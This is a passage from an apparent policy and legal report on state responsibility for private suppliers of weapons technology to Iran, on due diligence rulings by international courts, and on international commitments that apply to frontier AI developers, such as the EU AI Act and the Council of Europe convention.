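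The committee had no chair at the Council's annual briefing on 16 March 2026 because members were still negotiating who would lead the Council's committees. The United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), an independent bulletin on the Council's work. The committee had agreed on a programme for 2026, but Britain's representative, MacNaughtan, said in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the experts away from outreach events.

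The committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It agreed in December 2025 on how to conduct the review, and has asked governments to send updates for their matrices by the end of May 2026. South Korea has questioned whether the matrix template, which the committee last revised in 2017, still suits current science and technology. Algeria has told the Council that artificial intelligence makes the threat worse. Russia objects to bringing digital development and information security into the committee's work, and would probably object to a similar resolution for AI developers too.

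## Sanctions on companies or on their home states

Resolution 1540 sets no penalties, so a government that wants to stop a foreign supplier has to act alone or persuade the Security Council to impose sanctions in that case. The United States has usually acted alone, and has penalised named companies far more readily than the countries they operate from.

### How the penalties work

*Executive Order 13382* (Federal Register, 2005), signed by President George W. Bush in June 2005, blocks the property of people and organisations that spread weapons of mass destruction, and of those who support them. Its annex named eight organisations in North Korea, Iran and Syria, according to the US Treasury. The freeze covers only property under American jurisdiction, and a Chinese trading firm may own nothing there. But most international payments in dollars pass through banks in the United States, which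 must block any payment involving a listed firm. The Treasury can list a firm without a trial or advance warning, since a warning would give the firm time to move its money.

The Iran, North Korea and Syria Nonproliferation Act, which took its present form in 2006, is milder. It covers transfers to or from Iran since 1999, Syria since 2005 and North Korea since 2006, according to the US State Department's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons*. The goods must be on an international control list or able to contribute materially to a weapons programme. The department may then bar the supplier from any or all of American government contracts, arms purchases and licences for dual-use goods, according to the legal summary *OFAC Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*. The act does not freeze money, so a supplier that sells nothing to the American government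 and buys no American technology loses little.

Unlike either American law, a UN listing gives the firm's home state a duty. Security Council Resolution 1737 of December 2006 ordered every country to freeze the assets of the people and organisations listed for their part in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. If the Council listed a Chinese firm, China would have to freeze the firm's accounts in China. The Council set up a committee of all its members to add names. A proposal fails if any member objects within 10 days (Sedehi, 2026, *UN Sanctions on Iran*), so any member, including China, can block a proposal to list one of its own companies.

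Penalties on states are older than penalties on companies. American laws of 1976 and 1977, named after Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, cut off aid to countries that supply or receive equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium outside full international inspection. The president can waive the cutoff. In 1979 the United States stopped most aid to Pakistan over its enrichment plant. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and aid resumed within about two years. The United States cut it off again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

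### Li Fangwei and his renamed firms

Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman better known in the United States as Karl Lee, ran LIMMT Economic and Trade from the port city of Dalian. The Diplomat's *Wanted* (2014) reported that an American indictment called him a "principal contributor" to Iran's ballistic missile programme. The State Department first sanctioned LIMMT in 2004, according to a King's College London case study also titled *Wanted* (2014). From 2006 American companies could not do business with Li. In April 2009 the Manhattan district attorney charged him and LIMMT with deceiving banks about who was behind their payments.

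Li responded by trading under other names. Federal prosecutors said that between 2006 and 2014 he used Chinese front companies for more than 165 transactions in US dollars, worth over $8.5 million (US Department of Justice). The payments averaged roughly $50,000, too little to stand out at a large bank. But many of the companies were easy to link to LIMMT because they gave its address or a close variant.

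On 29 April 2014 the US State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to Li Fangwei's arrest or conviction, according to the notice reprinted in Iran Watch's *Reward for Information on Li Fangwei* (2014). The same day, prosecutors announced a new indictment, the Treasury listed eight more companies, and the government seized nearly $7 million that it attributed to his front companies (Time). The King's College researchers looked up the eight companies in Chinese company databases and found that they appeared to be only four firms, so counting listed names can exaggerate how much of a network the sanctions have reached.

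China's foreign ministry objected the next day, when Washington had already been naming Li's company for ten years. Its spokesman, Qin Gang, said China took export controls seriously and that anyone who broke its laws would be "severely punished" (East Idaho News' *China Raps US After $5M Bounty Placed on Alleged Weapons Supplier*).

This record weakens any claim that Beijing did not know, since China had the name, the company and the address. Resolution 1540 had required China to enforce effective export controls since 2004. Resolution 1737 required every state to take the necessary measures to prevent its nationals, or anyone on its territory, from supplying Iran with listed missile goods. China could still dispute what a particular shipment contained, or argue that an American accusation was not evidence in a Chinese court, but neither argument would excuse a failure to investigate.

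No American court has tried Li. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so the indictment can lead to a trial only if he travels to a country that will hand him over.

### Rocket fuel ingredients for Iran

Sodium perchlorate is a compound used in fireworks and signal flares. Chemists can convert it into ammonium perchlorate, which makes up about 70 percent of the fuel in most of Iran's solid-fuel missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Two Iranian Boxships Under Way With Suspected Rocket Fuel Cargoes* (2026). The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis told Morgan (2026), in *Suspected Chemical Shipments From China to Iran Raise Concerns*, that China has been a main source of it for Iran since at least the mid-2000s.

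Early in 2025 the *Golbon* and the *Jairan*, two ships of Iran's state shipping line, carried about 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate from China to the port of Bandar Abbas. Morgan cites European intelligence sources who thought this was enough for 200 to 260 missiles. On 26 April an explosion at the port killed at least 70 people, and the evidence suggests that sodium perchlorate caused it.

Three days later the United States sanctioned five companies in China, one in Iran and six people in Iran over purchases of sodium perchlorate and another propellant ingredient (The Algemeiner's *US Targets China, Iran-Based Firms in Fresh Iran Sanctions*). China has called the trade "normal commercial activity", and Chinese law does not control exports of sodium perchlorate. The chemical has civilian uses, but Andrea Sella, a chemist at University College London, told CNN that it has very few uses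 at this scale besides rocket fuel.

The trade continued after Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025, and another 2,000 tonnes arrived from China in September and October. In November the US Treasury sanctioned a network centred on three people it called the "MVM partnership". It said they had bought propellant ingredients from China for an Iranian state manufacturer since 2023 (Iran Watch's *Treasury Disrupts Iran’s Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*). If so, the partnership had operated for about two years before the United States listed it.

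The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Between the week before the attack and early April, at least five Iranian-operated ships left Gaolan, a chemical port in southern China, for Iran. They are suspected of carrying propellant ingredients because of where they loaded and what some had carried before, but this is unproven. The Maritime Executive pointed out that the Washington Post had no direct evidence for the two ships it identified in March, and that Iranian vessels carry mixed cargo on this route. Antena 3's *Suspiciuni că China se implică în războiul Iranului cu SUA* reports that Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment told the Post that China could have held the two ships in port with a customs delay and deliberately chose not to.

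Iran's defence ministry received about 1,300 air shipments containing dual-use parts from China in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on Iranian customs data and cited in The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*.

On 8 May, days before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, the United States sanctioned ten more people and companies, including Mustad, a Hong Kong company accused of arranging weapons purchases. In June the Treasury listed Mustad's director, two employees and its Shanghai subsidiary among nine new targets (i24NEWS, *US Treasury sanctions nine over Iran weapons procurement networks*, 2026). Dozens more Chinese and Hong Kong targets followed, and *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reported another 13 on 29 September, some of them in Russia and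 Pakistan.

None of these rounds penalised the Chinese state. In May 2025 the State Department blamed the Chinese Communist Party and Chinese companies for giving Iran economic and technical support, but the penalties it announced, over materials for making carbon fibre, fell on companies and individuals (Iran Watch's *Imposing Sanctions on China- and Iran-based Entities and Individuals* (2025)).

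### Whether the UN sanctions bind China again

The two ships of early 2025 broke no UN sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, the Security Council had ended its earlier resolutions on Iran. The missile restrictions that replaced them lapsed in October 2023. The position may have changed on 27 September 2025. According to the UN Secretariat and most Council members, six of the earlier resolutions, including Resolution 1737, came back into force that day.

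The UN sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure called snapback, set out in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Any party to the deal could notify the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could block the relief but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, and two attempts to keep or extend the relief failed.

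Russia, China and Iran say the notice was void, so all the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025. Sedehi sets out their main arguments. The deal provided for disputes to go to a joint commission, then foreign ministers, then an advisory board, over several weeks, and the Europeans had not completed these steps. The Europeans had raised the same objection against Iran when it cut back its commitments after the United States left the deal. The three governments also argue that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and could not rely on an agreement they had broken. The International Court of Justice has generally been cautious about such "clean hands" arguments.

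The Europeans have the better case on the wording. The snapback paragraph of Resolution 2231 requires a notice and the passing of 30 days, and does not make the deal's dispute steps a condition. The procedural objection is still serious, because the deal is annexed to the resolution and links the notice to those steps. No court has decided the matter. If the Europeans are right, China's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse a breach, since a state that misreads its obligations acts at its own risk.

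Even on the European view, Resolution 1737 does not clearly cover the propellant shipments. It requires states to stop supplies of goods on the Council's missile list, which names ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate. For unlisted goods, the duty applies if the exporting state itself determines that they would contribute to a missile able to carry a nuclear weapon, and China has made no such determination. An accuser would have to argue that no government could in good faith regard thousands of tonnes of a rocket fuel ingredient, bound for a country at war, as ordinary trade. That argument is reasonable, but much harder to win than a charge of shipping a listed item. Resolution 1540 adds little, because its controls also depend largely on lists.

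No UN body now examines such charges either. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported in September 2026 that the sanctions committee had not met in the year since its return. The committee sets its agenda by consensus. China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to investigate violations, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 members had supported and two had abstained on (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bound every member state. In June, Liberia had proposed that the UN Secretariat report on violations in the meantime (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). Another possibility is a monitoring team outside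 the UN, like the one several governments formed after Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024 (The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)).

Such a team could publish evidence but could not list a company or oblige China to act.

### Evidence on what works

The best-known evidence for penalties on states is Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), which argues that studies understate the effect of sanctions by looking only at cases where a government imposed them. Leaders who depend on American trade or protection, and who believe the threat of sanctions, never start a nuclear weapons programme, so these studies miss them. The states that start anyway are those with the least to lose, so sanctions against them usually fail.

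Miller tested this with a statistical analysis of which countries pursued nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that American sanctions since the late 1970s had deterred new programmes but had not halted existing ones. Other developments around that time, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could also explain a change in the late 1970s, although the statistical comparison and the two cases make coincidence less likely.

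His study concerns governments that want a bomb for themselves. Applying it to governments whose firms supply another country's weapons program is an inference, though the same reasoning applies. A threat against the home state should work best when that state depends on the country making the threat and expects it to follow through. China in 2026 is much less clearly dependent on the United States than South Korea was in the 1970s, and Washington's record on the ring magnets and the M-11 missiles gave China little reason to expect it to carry out its threats. Miller (2019) adds that sanctions relief must be prompt and meaningful once a government changes course, and suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes with the same country.

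Evidence on company sanctions is weaker, partly because the US government has often been slow to impose them. The Iran, North Korea and Syria act requires the State Department to produce a report every six months. *Nonproliferation* (2015), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had delivered six reports since 2006 instead of 18, at intervals averaging 16 months. The department cannot penalise a supplier under the act until a report has named it, so late reports delay penalties. By May 2015 the department had sanctioned 82 people and firms, on average 28 months after the end of the period in which they had made the transfers (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Royce Demands Obama Administration Comply with Law*). An opinion article in Forbes (2015) quotes the audit's finding that political concerns, such as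 international negotiations, could hold up a report.

The audit measured delays in penalties but did not test whether faster ones would have stopped anyone. A trader who learns of a penalty more than two years after the sale has had time to open another company. Iranian buyers also expect scrutiny. According to an American advisory, they route payments and goods through several parties and countries and falsify documents (US Department of Justice, 2023).

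Prosecution gives a clearer result when the home state carries it out. Germany jailed two businessmen in 1997 for arming Libya, and the Swiss case against the Tinners ended in convictions even though the cabinet had destroyed evidence. The American charges against Li led to front companies and a reward notice, but no conviction. These few public cases don't show how many suppliers the threat of prison deterred, but they do show that a state with custody of a supplier can secure a conviction when a foreign prosecutor cannot.

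### The case for each target

Sanctions on a company require no proof that a foreign state broke a rule. They also give the home state little reason to retaliate, because they affect only one trading firm. They spare workers and exporters who had no part in the sale.

Sanctions on companies also leave the home state's account unchallenged. When the United States listed the Khan network in 2009, it told Pakistan in advance that it accepted that the state was innocent of the most serious transfer. It has not gone that far with the propellant, but each listing still treats the trade as the work of particular firms. The home government could close the route by adding one chemical to its control list, and it faces no penalty for leaving it off. A supplier can switch to a new company name in weeks. Brett Erickson, a sanctions consultant, said that the narrow listings of May 2026 gave Iran time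 to find other suppliers (The Standard's *US imposes sanctions on companies it accuses of aiding Iran's weapons sector*).

Penalties on the home state put pressure on the government, which can act to stop the breaches. They may have worked on China, which introduced missile export controls less than a year after the 2001 ban on satellite exports to the country. But governments weigh broad penalties against everything else they want from the other state. The United States resumed aid to Pakistan because of Afghanistan. In August 2026 it stopped short of sanctioning major Chinese banks, reportedly to avoid a wider confrontation with Beijing (Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*).

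Neither sanctions on companies nor sanctions on their home states have a good record against a powerful home state that does not want to stop the trade. Company sanctions make more sense when the home government would stop a supplier if it knew about the sale, because the listing identifies the supplier. Once Washington has repeatedly listed the same supplier and the government has done nothing, another company listing adds little, and the case for penalizing the state becomes much stronger.

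| Case | Target of the penalty | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's enrichment plant, 1979 | Pakistan, through an aid cut-off | Aid resumed within about two years, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb |
| M-11 missile equipment, 1993 | China's missile-related sectors | Washington lifted the penalty in 1994 for a promise, and later confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles |
| Ring magnets, 1996 | Nobody | China issued nuclear export controls in 1997 |
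| Chemical suppliers to Iran, 1997 | Three companies and five people | Washington sanctioned one of the companies again in 2001 and one of the people in 2002 |
| China Metallurgical, 2001 | The company and satellite exports to all of China | China published missile export controls in 2002 |
| Khan network, 2009 | 13 people and three firms | A Pakistani court ended Khan's house arrest within weeks |
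| Li Fangwei, 2004 to 2014 | Li and his companies | He traded through front companies, and no American court has tried him |
| Propellant suppliers, April 2025 | Six companies and six people | Another 2,000 tonnes reached Iran that autumn |
| Mustad, May 2026 | The Hong Kong company | The Treasury listed its director, two employees and its Shanghai subsidiary in June |

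## How courts developed due diligence, 2010 to 2025

International courts worked out much of what due diligence now requires in cases about pulp mills, seabed mining, fishing boats and greenhouse gases. None appears to have decided whether a government did enough to stop a private weapons supplier.

### Pulp mills on a shared river

The River Uruguay separates Argentina from Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a government planning works likely to affect the water must first inform a joint river commission, so that the other country can object. Uruguay authorised two foreign companies, ENCE of Spain and Botnia of Finland, to build pulp mills on its bank near the town of Fray Bentos, and Argentina sued in 2006. ENCE's sponsors abandoned their project that September, according to the legal scholars Maljean-Dubois and Richard, but Botnia built its mill a few kilometres downstream.

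In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duties to cooperate with Argentina and the river commission while the companies were planning the mills, but had not breached its duties to protect the river by authorising the Botnia mill.

Uruguay breached its procedural obligations by granting environmental permits without first sending Argentina an environmental impact assessment (International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute*). The Court added that general international law may now require such an assessment for any industrial project that risks significant cross-border harm, though each state decides what the assessment must contain.

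The pollution claim was much harder to prove. The Court held that due diligence requires suitable rules, vigilance in enforcing them, and monitoring of private as well as public operators. But according to Cariboni (2010), in *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*, the Court saw "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had fallen short. Poor monitoring is much harder for an outsider to show than a missed notification, which is evident from the dates on two documents.

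The Court held that its declaration of Uruguay's breach was sufficient satisfaction, and it refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation.

### The "obligation to ensure" on the seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a member state sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which manages the area. Nauru, a small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor a company that planned to explore the deep seabed for minerals, but worried about who would pay if the company caused damage. After a proposal from Nauru, the Authority asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state owes. The eleven judges of the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities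 in the Area* (2011).

The Convention gives the sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that its contractor follows the mining rules. The Chamber held that the sponsor must use adequate means and do its utmost to make the contractor comply, but need not succeed every time. It explained that treaties often use "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every private violation, but unsatisfactory to say only that private conduct is not the state's own. This reasoning supports reading Article VI(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its "necessary measures to ensure", as a duty of effort too.

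A sponsor has to pass laws and regulations, back them with administrative measures, and keep them in force for the length of the contractor's contract. The measures may include active supervision of the contractor, and the sponsor must update them when standards change. Signing an agreement with the contractor is not enough, because other states could not enforce it and might never see it.

The sponsoring state also has duties of its own, such as applying a precautionary approach and making sure that victims of pollution can claim compensation in its courts. If it breaches one of these, it cannot escape liability by showing that it regulated the contractor properly.

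### Why riskier activities need more care

The Chamber called due diligence a "variable concept". Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than commercial extraction, so a sponsoring state has to be stricter at each stage. The *Alabama* arbitrators had also tied the care a neutral owed to the danger that a lapse would create. A single standard would be wasteful for harmless activities or too lax for dangerous ones. An export office might reasonably pass ordinary steel pipe after checking the paperwork, but for centrifuge rotors it should find out who will use them and where.

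The required care also rises as knowledge improves, but a sponsoring state that disregards "plausible indications" of a risk breaches its duty even if the science is unsettled. By this standard, Bonn's complaint in 1989 that the early intelligence on Rabta was vague would have been a weak excuse for doing so little with the embassy's tip.

The general duty is the same for rich and poor sponsoring states. The Chamber feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter rules, creating sponsoring states "of convenience". But it accepted that the precautionary duty may be stricter for states with more scientific and technical capability.

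### The liability gap

A sponsor that fails in its duty may have to compensate for the full damage, but only if the contractor caused damage and the claimant proves that the sponsor's failure led to it. The Chamber rejected strict liability, which would make the sponsor pay even when it was not at fault.

Suppose a contractor causes $500 million of damage and can pay only $100 million. If the sponsor had good laws and enforced them, it owes nothing, and the victims lose the other $400 million. The result is the same if the sponsor was careless but its carelessness did not cause the damage. Some governments had argued that the sponsor should cover the remainder. The Chamber found no basis for this in the Convention or in general international law, and suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund to cover such losses.

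The seabed rule is more lenient than the absolute liability that governments accepted for space objects, but it gives a sponsoring state a strong reason to legislate, since good laws and supervision protect it from claims. The rule can leave some damage uncompensated, and this gap will probably be widest for the most dangerous activities, where the damage is most likely to exceed what a company can pay.

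### Fishing boats in other countries' waters

The fisheries case dealt with companies operating far from their home state. *ITLOS Advisory Opinion* (Stephens, 2015) describes how seven West African countries in a regional fisheries commission were losing fish to illegal and unreported fishing in their waters. The commission asked the tribunal what flag states, the countries where the boats are registered, were obliged to do about it. The full tribunal's power to give such opinions was controversial until it held that it had that power (Becker (2017), in *Request for an Advisory Opinion Submitted by the Sub-regional Fisheries Commission (SRFC)*).

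ITLOS (2015) replied, by 18 votes to 2, that a boat's illegal fishing is not in itself attributable to the flag state. The flag state is liable if it fails to exercise due diligence over its boats, but not if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures. If a coastal state reports a boat, the flag state must investigate, take any action needed to remedy the situation, and tell the coastal state what it did.

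This duty to respond would be useful against suppliers of weapons technology. China answered the American accusations against Li Fangwei with general assurances, but under a flag state's duties it would have had to investigate his company and report back. However, the tribunal derived those duties from the law of the sea, and no treaty imposes the same procedure on the home states of exporters.

### Private emitters

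In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly its opinion on states' duties over climate change. The private actors at issue were all the companies and people who emit greenhouse gases. Some governments argued that states cannot be responsible for private emissions because those emissions are not attributable to them.

The Court replied that due diligence requires states to regulate private actors. A state is therefore accused of its own failure to regulate, and the question of attributing the emitters' conduct to it "does not arise". A state may be responsible if it did not adopt the laws and regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Granting licences for fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may also be part of a wrongful failure to act.

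A government cannot defend itself against a claim of this kind by arguing that the company acted on its own if the government had a duty to control the company. Governments now have such a duty for weapons technology under Resolution 1540.

A state that has a duty to adopt climate policies must adopt ones that can achieve their goal. Adopting them as a "mere formality" is not enough. The Court also rejected the excuse that each state's share of the problem is small. Although many emitters in many countries cause the harm together, any injured state may bring a claim against each state that has committed a wrongful act.

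A state may have to repeal a law or revoke another measure to stop a breach, even if nobody can show damage. States that have suffered no injury can also demand that it do so, because the climate is a shared concern.

To obtain compensation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The Court did not accept some governments' argument that such a link was impossible to establish for climate damage, or others' argument that judges should presume it. If the link exists but the amount of damage is uncertain, judges may in exceptional cases award a lump sum.

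Savaresi and McVey (2025), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, expect the opinion to have potentially far-reaching consequences for the regulation of private emitters. Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* notes that advisory opinions are highly persuasive but do not bind states. The seabed and fisheries rulings were also advisory, so of the four rulings only *Pulp Mills* judged a particular government's conduct, and none ordered a government to pay compensation.

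### Cyberspace

A hacker can use a rented server in one country to attack a hospital in another without the knowledge of the government where the server is. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts using information technology.

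The wording did not cover private hackers, because internationally wrongful acts are breaches by states. A second UN group added in 2021 that a state should not let another state or a non-state actor use its territory in this way. The group also said that if a victim notifies a government in good faith, the government should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with the attack. It did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks.

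The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, treats due diligence as binding law. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. Most of the group did not think a state had to take general preventive measures. This makes the duty narrower than the one in environmental law, which requires a state to regulate and assess dangerous activities before any harm occurs.

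The *Manual* is the work of private experts and is not binding. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland have said that due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation. The United States, Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not persuaded, mainly because they see too little state practice to support such a rule. New Zealand added that any future duty should apply only if the state actually knows of the activity, which is harder to prove than that the state "must have known", the standard in *Corfu Channel*.

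The disagreement is partly about whether a new technology needs its own rule. If *Corfu Channel* covers everything that happens on a state's territory, it covers servers, and the lack of cyber practice proves little. The sceptics' position makes more sense if each field has to develop its own duty. The sceptics are probably also wary of countermeasures. If the duty is binding and a government does too little about a private hacker, the victim state may retaliate against that government without proving that the government was behind the attack. Countries that host many of the world's servers would be the most exposed.

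### A general rule or a standard within specific duties

Scholars disagree over whether due diligence exists apart from particular duties. International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out states' duties, from secondary rules on responsibility for breaking them, such as those in the International Law Commission's Articles. On the conventional view, due diligence belongs to the primary rules, as the standard for how hard a state must try to fulfil a particular duty. On this view, an accuser who cannot identify such a duty has no claim, however careless the government was.

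Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, proposes a general secondary rule on due diligence, which would develop the law on when states are responsible for private conduct. The International Law Commission treated due diligence as a possible secondary rule while drafting its Articles on State Responsibility, but left it out of the final text. The Commission built several other provisions by generalising from primary rules, and he suggests that future practice could develop a due diligence rule in the same way.

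A general due diligence rule would help an accusing state most where no treaty covers the conduct, as was the case when West German firms equipped Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. But it would make governments answerable for private conduct they never agreed to restrain. Governments might also not know which conduct they had to restrain, unless the rule still depended on some other obligation.

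The four rulings fit the conventional view better. Each applied the test to an existing duty, from the river treaty, the law of the sea or, in the climate opinion, customary environmental law and the climate treaties. Their strongest support for a broader rule is that the International Court of Justice traced the environmental duty back through *Corfu Channel*, which was not an environmental case, but the Court still described that duty as a rule of customary environmental law.

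### The elements of the test

The Court listed most of the factors below in its climate opinion, and the duty to act on a report comes from the fisheries opinion. An accuser could use them to argue about a government's conduct in another field if a specific duty of diligence applied there.

- **Risk.** Judges weigh how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. A small chance of very grave harm can call for strict measures.
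- **Knowledge.** A government has to look for the information it needs to assess the risk, so failing to ask is not a defence if it had the means to find out.
- **Precaution.** Scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm.
- **Laws and enforcement.** The state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism that cover private operators, and it must be vigilant in making them work.
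- **Prior assessment.** The government must have the risks of a dangerous activity assessed before allowing it.
- **Notification.** It must notify and consult other states in good faith if this is necessary to decide how to prevent significant harm to them.
- **Response to reports.** If another state reports a violation, the government must investigate and tell that state what it did.
- **International standards.** Non-binding standards count as evidence of what a careful government would do.
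- **Available technology.** Governments should use readily available means of reducing a risk, taking their cost into account.
- **Capability.** Rich states with strong institutions must do more than poor ones, but limited means do not excuse a state from making an effort or justify undue delay.

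## International commitments that reach AI developers

A claim that a government failed to restrain a frontier AI developer would need a specific duty of diligence, like those that courts have applied to rivers and the seabed. As of late November 2026, no international agreement set a binding cap on AI models' capabilities or the computing power companies may use to train them. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still calling for common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The main existing instruments make other demands, and most are not legally binding.

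| Instrument | Who is bound | To what | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Addressing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The state |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Companies that put models on the EU market | Testing models, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents | The company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody in law; six companies and the US president signed | Internal controls and outside audits | Nobody in law |
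| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nobody in law; governments and companies signed | Shutdown mechanisms, evaluations and information sharing | Nobody in law |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten governments, apparently only politically | Protecting AI technology and its supply chains | Nobody in law |
| US–China understandings, September and November 2026 | Two governments, probably only politically | Warning each other of incidents and keeping humans in military decisions | Probably nobody in law |

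### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the convention as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

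That duty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Article 3 gives each party more freedom in how it treats all other companies, including a frontier developer that sells to the public. The party must "address" the risks these companies create, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

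This choice was a compromise. The United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, wanted the treaty to exclude private companies unless a government chose to include them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wanted the treaty to cover them. China did not take part.

A government that promised other measures and then took none would be in breach, much like a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that never passed a law. A government with a weak law would be harder to accuse, because it could say it considered the law appropriate. The treaty has few standards for judging such a law. The drafters deliberately kept its principles "at a high level of generality", according to the official commentary, which Druzin and colleagues quote.

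The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model without the treaty applying, although it probably would apply if a test damaged a hospital's computers. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on particular uses of AI, but it does not require any party to impose one, and it does not cover the training of models.

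The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and binds only the states that ratify. The United States signed in September 2024, but signing did not make it a party. Parties report to a conference of their representatives, which cannot impose fines.

### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates developers directly. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this threshold, but may argue that the model does not present such a risk.

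A developer of one of these models must:

- evaluate it, including by having testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The training figure is easily mistaken for a cap. A developer may exceed it a hundredfold if it carries out these duties.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers make the EU AI Act the strongest law in this group, but they depend on access to the European market. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally is mostly outside the Act.

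Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction, although it requires some systems to have a way to be switched off. This is a fair criticism of the Act's bans, which target specific uses of AI. But it is too harsh on the rules for the largest models, because the Act's preamble lists weapons development and loss of human control among the risks developers should consider.

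The Act places no obligations on a developer's home state, so if an American developer breaks it, the United States has not broken any promise to the EU. The fine works much like sanctions on a company, except that the company can appeal to the EU's courts. The American government has opposed such fines on its companies.

### Promises that companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team and an independent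 outside auditor each check that the controls work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking or making other unintended use of computer systems, according to the text in The Western Journal. This is the promise that matters most to other countries, but they cannot enforce it. The accord is not a law, and it names no government auditor or common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company that broke its promise might face a claim under American consumer law for misleading its customers, but a foreign hospital whose network a model had hacked could not base a claim on the accord.

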